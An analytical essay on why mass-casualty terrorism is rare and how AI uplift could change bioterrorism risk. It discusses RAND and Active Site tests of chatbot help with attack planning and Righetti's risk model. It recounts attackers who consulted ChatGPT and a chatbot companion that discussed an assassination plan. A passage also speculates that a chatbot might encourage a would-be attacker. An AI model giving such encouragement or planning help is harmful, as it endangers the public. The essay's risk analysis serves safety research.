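Killing dozens of people takes neither rare skills nor much money, but hardly anyone does it. The Institute for Economics & Peace counted 53 terrorist attacks in Western countries in 2025, which killed 57 people. Lack of ability can't explain such low numbers, and police work can explain only part of them, since the police have little to notice when someone acts alone and prepares little. The most likely reason is that very few people want to do it. Gwern similarly says in an appendix to the companion essay that people have great destructive power but would lose the comforts and the life they value if they used it.

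Groups that kill regularly also hold back. In Burkina Faso, civilian deaths from terrorism fell from 996 in 2024 to 157 in 2025, while deaths among soldiers and police rose from 419 to 643. The institute believes that jihadists in the region are attacking fewer civilians because they want to win over the people in territory they have taken. A group that could storm army bases could presumably have kept killing villagers at the old rate. This supports Gwern's view that killing is not the main aim, but the reason for the restraint is political, as the strategic model would predict.

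Attacks that kill very many people are rare mostly because few people want mass death, but that cannot explain why groups that did want it, and worked at it for years, killed so few people.

### Those who tried mostly failed

The clearest case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs, tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, which recruited trained scientists. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people. It also ran what Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group discovered so far. That programme failed repeatedly, but the failures did not deter the cult. Aum clearly had the motive, so its low death toll must be due mainly to lack of ability.

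Aum had already attacked with such weapons before Tokyo. CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig with Marc Sageman as a contributor, also covers these earlier, less known attacks. Aum therefore had money and time to learn from its mistakes, but still fell far short of killing hundreds.

The Islamic State had even more resources. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and ruled more people than live in New York City, whom it could tax as it liked. It used crude chemical weapons dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces, and between 2015 and 2017 it tried to make a more dangerous one, but the result was weak. Meanwhile it killed many people by ordinary means. According to START, its attacks in Iraq alone killed an average of more than 500 people a month between June 2014 and July 2017. Reluctance to kill does not explain why its chemical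 programme failed, although the group may not have tried its hardest to make a weapon it could do without.

The anthrax letters of 2001 are harder to interpret. They killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government biological weapons researcher, was solely responsible. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, a leading specialist with access to secure laboratories killed about a tenth as many people as Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group. This may be because these weapons are hard to use even for an expert, or because Ivins did not want to kill many people. Gwern remembers the letters frightening the country at least as much as September 11 had, despite the low death toll.

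After the Tokyo attack, many experts expected a worse one. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack happened. They seem to have assumed that a group with Aum's ambitions would soon become able to carry them out.

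### Weapons with few uses

Other groups may never have tried because they had no use for such weapons. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience about why biological attacks are so rare. They told her that biological weapons are hard to make and work poorly. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it reaches, and can't protect his own side without giving the plan away. For almost any practical purpose, conventional weapons are cheaper and more predictable. By Olvera's count, the anthrax letters are the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s.

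The casualty data fit this view. Clauset and colleagues found that only 19 of the 10,878 attacks that had killed or injured anyone were chemical or biological. If many groups wanted these weapons but lacked the skill to use them well, one might expect more small, clumsy attacks. However, the figures exclude attempts that hurt nobody, so they can't be used to distinguish groups that never tried from groups that failed completely.

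The argument works best for groups with something to lose. A movement that wants to govern a territory has good reason to avoid a weapon that could kill its own supporters. Aum, which expected the end of the world, had much less reason to do so. The argument also relies on the strategic model, in which attackers weigh the drawbacks of an attack against their aims, so it explains little about a lone actor who has no aim beyond killing.

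The rarity of these attacks is also less reassuring because their size can vary so much. Clauset and colleagues estimated an exponent of only 1.5 for the 19 chemical and biological attacks, counting injuries as well as deaths. When the exponent is below 2, the largest events dominate the total so much that the average has no stable value. But the estimate depends on very few cases, and they point out that the casualty figure for the largest, the Tokyo attack, is too high. It is safest to conclude that we can learn very little from past attacks about how bad the worst one could be.

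### Plots that the police stopped

Police and intelligence services prevent many attacks. Between 2022 and 2025, they foiled 68 percent of plots involving only adults and 97 percent of those involving a minor, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. Lone actors were three times as likely to carry out an attack as groups of two or more. This suggests that ambitious plots are especially vulnerable, because they tend to need more people and time, and each extra member might talk or attract attention.

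Competition between terrorists and the state could even produce the heavy tail. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes an earlier proposal by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch in which the two sides compete over which planned attacks are carried out, and large plans are much less likely to survive than small ones. Under suitable assumptions, the sizes of the surviving attacks follow a power law. But many other processes produce power laws, so the pattern by itself is not evidence that policing is the cause.

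Foiled plots can't account for most of the rarity either. If the police stop 68 percent of adult plots, the same plotters would carry out about three times as many attacks without police intervention. Many more people would die, but mass-harm attacks would still be rare. The effect of policing could be larger, because fear of arrest deters some people from starting a plot, or smaller, because some of the foiled plots would have failed anyway.

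The Sahel, the belt of Africa south of the Sahara, offers a rough test of whether policing is the main obstacle to such attacks. More than half of the world's terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred there, often in border areas where the state has little control. If policing were the main obstacle, attacks that kill hundreds should be common there, but the deadliest killed 120 people. The police also did not stop Aum, although it had attacked before and had thousands of members.

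### Motive and ability together

Simple mass killing needs little skill, so it must be rare mostly because few people want to do it. Attacks with advanced weapons are rare even among groups that badly wanted to carry them out, mostly because those groups lacked the ability. Such an attack needs people with both the motive and the ability, and each is uncommon. Aum tried to get around this by recruiting scientists, with little success.

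The number of people with this ability is very uncertain. Olvera wanted to know how AI might change the risk, so he asked two experts how many Americans have the means to misuse the genome of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with about 100,000 academic biologists and doctoral students, removed those without the necessary skills or equipment, and arrived at 6,000 to 10,000. He thought that including the private sector could multiply this by 1.5 to 3, for a total of 9,000 to 30,000. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people but arrived at only 40 to 70, because he made stricter cuts for knowledge, equipment and the chance to work unsupervised for a long time.

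The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. Most of the disagreement was about how hard one technical step is and whether colleagues would notice what was going on. Olvera used the higher figure as a rough guide.

To see why the gap matters, suppose for illustration that one person in 100,000 would carry out a mass-harm attack if able to. We would then expect 0.3 such attackers among 30,000 capable people, but 0.0005 among 50. Both figures assume that capable people are as likely as anyone else to want mass death. Years of training and a career to lose may make them less likely. But if the FBI was right about Ivins, the only person to have killed anyone with a biological weapon in the United States this century came from this group.

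## What the argument implies for AI-assisted attacks

A mass-harm attack needs someone who wants to kill very many people and is able to do it. AI could give many more people that ability. Researchers call the increase in a person's ability to do harm from using an AI system "uplift". If Gwern is right, most terrorists would have little use for uplift, because they are not trying to kill as many people as they can. But a few unusual people would be enough to carry out such an attack, and an argument about typical terrorists may not apply to them.

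Gwern does not appear to have written about what the argument means for AI misuse, and few others have applied it to that question. The only examples are a short exchange between LessWrong readers and Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which lists the essay among the reasons to think that few people would attempt a biological attack.

### Incompetent or uninterested

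The exchange was about a test by RAND (2024) of whether chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), help people plan biological attacks. The test found no measurable help, and the LessWrong post about it was titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*. One reader asked whether a result from teams of researchers applied to real terrorists, who are "notoriously incompetent", and linked to Gwern's companion essay. Another objected that Gwern says only that terrorists are not trying to maximise deaths, and makes no claim about their scientific competence.

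The abstract of *Terrorism Is Not Effective* describes most terrorists as "incompetent, impulsive" and poorly prepared. But Gwern treats this incompetence mainly as a sign that killing matters less to them than other things.

How much AI could help terrorists depends on why they kill so few people. If they lack skill, a capable assistant could make them much deadlier. If they don't much care about being effective, they may never ask for help, or may ignore advice that would make an elaborate plan less enjoyable. The first reader accepted that Gwern blames social incentives, but pointed to possible exceptions. A group might have one member who really does want to kill. A chatbot might offer encouragement along with a better plan. And a lone actor, with nobody else's ideas to draw on, might gain more from a chatbot than a team of researchers would.

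### What has changed since RAND's test

RAND gave twelve teams of three people seven weeks to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. All the teams could use the internet, and eight also had a chatbot from 2023. Each scenario had two of these eight teams, using different chatbots (Walsh 2024). Experts scored the plans. The scores with and without a chatbot did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and no plan was good enough to work.

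With so few teams, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. RAND thought that differences between the teams' members probably mattered more than access to a chatbot. Of three extra teams with different backgrounds, two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology, which makes them the closest to the terrorists the LessWrong reader had in mind. They came last and third from last among all fifteen teams, despite having a chatbot. But no similar team worked without one, so we can't tell whether the chatbot helped them.

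AI has improved a great deal since then. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. But doing laboratory work is harder than answering questions about it. The nonprofit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five biology tasks in a laboratory, with either a mid-2025 chatbot or only the internet. Between 5 and 7 percent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the chatbot made no significant difference. Participants often said YouTube had helped them most.

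That result is also out of date, because today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. More importantly for Gwern's argument, all these tests used volunteers, so the results can show whether AI makes people more capable, but not whether people who want to kill would use it.

### Why terrorist groups may gain little

Most terrorist groups are cautious about new weapons. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian explain why in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026). A new device that doesn't work wastes money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to it. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the past decade. Terrorists have adopted new means of communication much faster, from newspapers in the 19th century to social media in the 21st. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to matter most in propaganda, recruitment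 and similar work.

Olvera points out that AI makes conventional attacks and cyberattacks easier as well as biological ones, so it has not yet changed which weapon best suits most attackers.

This case for reassurance fits Gwern's argument less well than it seems to. Byman and Subrahmanian think terrorists choose simple methods because those methods work, which is close to the strategic model. Gwern thinks terrorists prefer exotic and difficult plots, and he counts bombings among them. If he is right, some groups might use AI to attempt a grand project because it is exciting to talk about. They would probably do it badly, as Aum Shinrikyo did with its weapons, but a better AI assistant would correct more of their mistakes.

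### Ability for people who already want to kill

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is more worried about individuals. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that ability and motive now tend not to occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career, and therefore a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" may want to kill many people but lacks the skill and patience. Amodei fears that AI will give such loners the ability to release a plague, even though they lack the specialist's reasons for restraint.

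Amodei then considers what he calls the best objection, that people who could use AI this way may not want to. This is close to Gwern's argument, although Amodei doesn't mention him. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent men. It could also take months of work, even with AI guiding each step. Amodei thinks these deterrents are too weak to rely on. Motives change, and some ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, have been very patient. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he thinks there is a serious risk of a major one across millions of people and a few years.

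His argument doesn't depend on there being many such people, so it is compatible with most of what Gwern says about typical terrorists. It does depend on AI replacing patience and practical skill as well as knowledge, and the Active Site study suggests that in mid-2025 AI did not do so for most novices. Amodei reported that Anthropic's measurements at about that time suggested, by contrast, that AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

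The journalist Peter Bergen (2026) raises a similar worry in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, after years of exaggerated warnings. In November 2001, Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons, though the nuclear claim was almost certainly a bluff. Fear of such weapons helped lead the United States to invade Iraq, yet over the next two decades terrorists managed only crude ones. Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology could now lower the barriers that kept them from making better ones.

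One of his reasons is that the warnings now come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. This is weak evidence about terrorism, since those leaders know much more about what their models can do than about who would misuse them. He also notes that terrorists are often well educated. Of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied scientific or technical subjects. But terrorist groups have been able to recruit such people for decades without producing an effective biological weapon, so the case that things have changed depends on AI giving these recruits abilities that their education did not.

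### What fewer willing people would change

We can use invented numbers to see how far Gwern's argument offsets a rise in ability. Suppose that 100 people a year are willing to carry out a mass-harm attack, and that AI raises the share of them who are able to from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Suppose also that Gwern's argument convinces us that only 10 people a year are willing. The expected number of attackers is the number of willing people multiplied by the share who are able, so AI raises it a hundredfold and Gwern's argument lowers our estimate of it tenfold.

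| Willing people a year (invented) | Share who are able (invented) | Expected attackers a year | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 years |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 year |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 10 years |

If there are a tenth as many willing people, the risk is a tenth as high both before and after AI, but AI still multiplies it by 100. Someone who first assumed 100 willing people a year and no AI, then changed both assumptions, would end up with ten times the original risk. To cancel the rise, there would have to be only one willing person a year.

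Righetti, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, built a more detailed model of this kind. It covers only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and start when an individual or a group of up to five releases a virus. In his AI scenario, the share of science and engineering graduates who can do the laboratory work rises from 1 percent to 11 percent, AI also helps them plan, and nobody adds new safeguards. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates.

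| Estimate | Without this AI help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make such a virus (Righetti) | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (Righetti) | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (reviewers' median) | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year (Righetti) | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths a year (reviewers' median) | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The expected deaths are averages. In nearly every year nobody would die in such an epidemic, but in a rare year millions could. The yearly chance is also very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range for it in the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to almost 13 percent.

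In Righetti's model, the number of people capable of an attack rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because he assumes that most of the newly capable people are less likely to try. He puts the rate of attempts at 0.3 a year per million laboratory biologists with doctorates, and at a tenth of that for science graduates. He reasons that specialists are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to succeed. Amodei instead assumes that specialists are the least likely to want mass death. If Amodei is right, spreading the ability to other people adds more danger than Righetti estimates.

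Righetti also assumes that people outside the specialist group would be twice as likely to attempt an attack once AI had improved their chances. Without this assumption, the risk in his AI scenario would be about 40 percent lower. The desire to attack and the ability to do so may therefore be less independent than I assumed when I multiplied them.

Gwern's argument bears on these rates of attempts, but they are the hardest part of the model to estimate. One of Righetti's methods relies on about two cases, over 30 years, of science graduates who might have tried to cause an epidemic. Another starts from the number of known attempts to assassinate American presidents. Secret or abandoned plots may be missing from public records. Some experts told him that the true number of people in the United States who intend to use one particular poison is more than 30 times what the public cases suggest.

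### Whether the theory covers loners

Friendship and status explain little about someone who plans an attack alone. Truly solitary attackers may be as rare as Gwern thinks, but nothing in his argument suggests they would refuse a deadlier weapon.

The reasons that restrain terrorist groups may also be weaker for people who act mainly out of hatred of society and want to bring about its collapse. The FBI now classes them as "nihilistic violent extremists." In the CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian think that these extremists and apocalyptic cults pose a bigger biological weapons threat than ordinary terrorist groups. Many of these extremists and cults want mass casualties and have no supporters to lose.

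There is still reason to doubt that many loners would attempt anything so difficult. They usually choose simple plots, and someone who can already kill dozens with little preparation has no obvious need to spend months on a project. Transformer adds that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This is good evidence that most trained biologists don't want to carry one out, but much weaker evidence about angry people without the training, whom AI would help most.

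A chatbot could also supply some of the expertise that once required another person, which could let a loner do without accomplices who might give the plot away. But the company running the chatbot may notice the conversations and report them.

### Whether a chatbot can replace friends

The recruitment studies suggest that friends and relatives bring many people into terrorist groups. If a chatbot could do the same, AI might increase the number of people willing to carry out attacks as well as the number able to.

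In the best-known case, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He had talked with Sarai, a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, about his plan to assassinate Queen Elizabeth, and a British court later convicted him of treason. The case shows that someone can confide in a chatbot about a planned killing as he might in a friend, but a single case can't show whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

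A chatbot can do some of what friends do, such as answer questions, agree with a grievance and keep up a conversation for months. Byman and Subrahmanian think these uses could matter most for isolated people, but stress that most isolated people never become terrorists. A chatbot can't easily supply the pressure of a small cell whose members have promised one another to die. Gwern expected online friends to be worse than friends in person at shaming people into action, and by that reasoning a chatbot should be worse still.

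The social explanation also allows for the opposite effect. If some recruits mainly want company, a chatbot that provides it might give them less reason to join a violent group. Nobody has shown that this happens. It would depend on whether people want to feel listened to or want the shared danger and status that make terrorist groups close-knit.

### AI in recorded plots

Terrorists already use AI for more than propaganda. Bergen describes a study published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They said the group had used AI to plan attacks and to help with weapons, though not weapons of mass destruction. Members of the Islamic State had come to train them in person. Even this new technology reached the group through personal contact, much as one would expect from the social explanation.

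Individuals have used AI too. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Ryan Brobst lists a January 2025 bombing in Las Vegas, which police called the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. He also lists a February 2026 school shooting in Canada, before which the attacker allegedly consulted ChatGPT. Indian investigators reportedly say that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about explosives.

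None of these accounts shows that AI made an attack deadlier. Showing that would require knowing what the attackers could have done without it, and the Delhi suspect's use of YouTube shows how hard that is to judge. Interviews with former members can reveal how a group used AI, but they are a poor way to measure how many more people the group killed because of it.

Brobst thinks AI companies pay too much attention to exotic weapons and too little to ordinary attacks. He notes that attacks often fail because of poor logistics and technical incompetence, and that similar attacks have had very different death tolls. By his count, the Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. He attributes most of the difference to knowledge and planning, which AI could improve.

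This kind of uplift would help people who already carry out attacks and whose mistakes now keep many of the death tolls low. They would not need the rare wish to cause an epidemic. Gwern's argument implies that some of them would not bother to use the help, because killing more people is not their main aim. But Timothy McVeigh, whom Gwern fits into the theory by pointing to his social ties, carried out the Oklahoma City bombing and wanted to kill on a large scale despite those ties.
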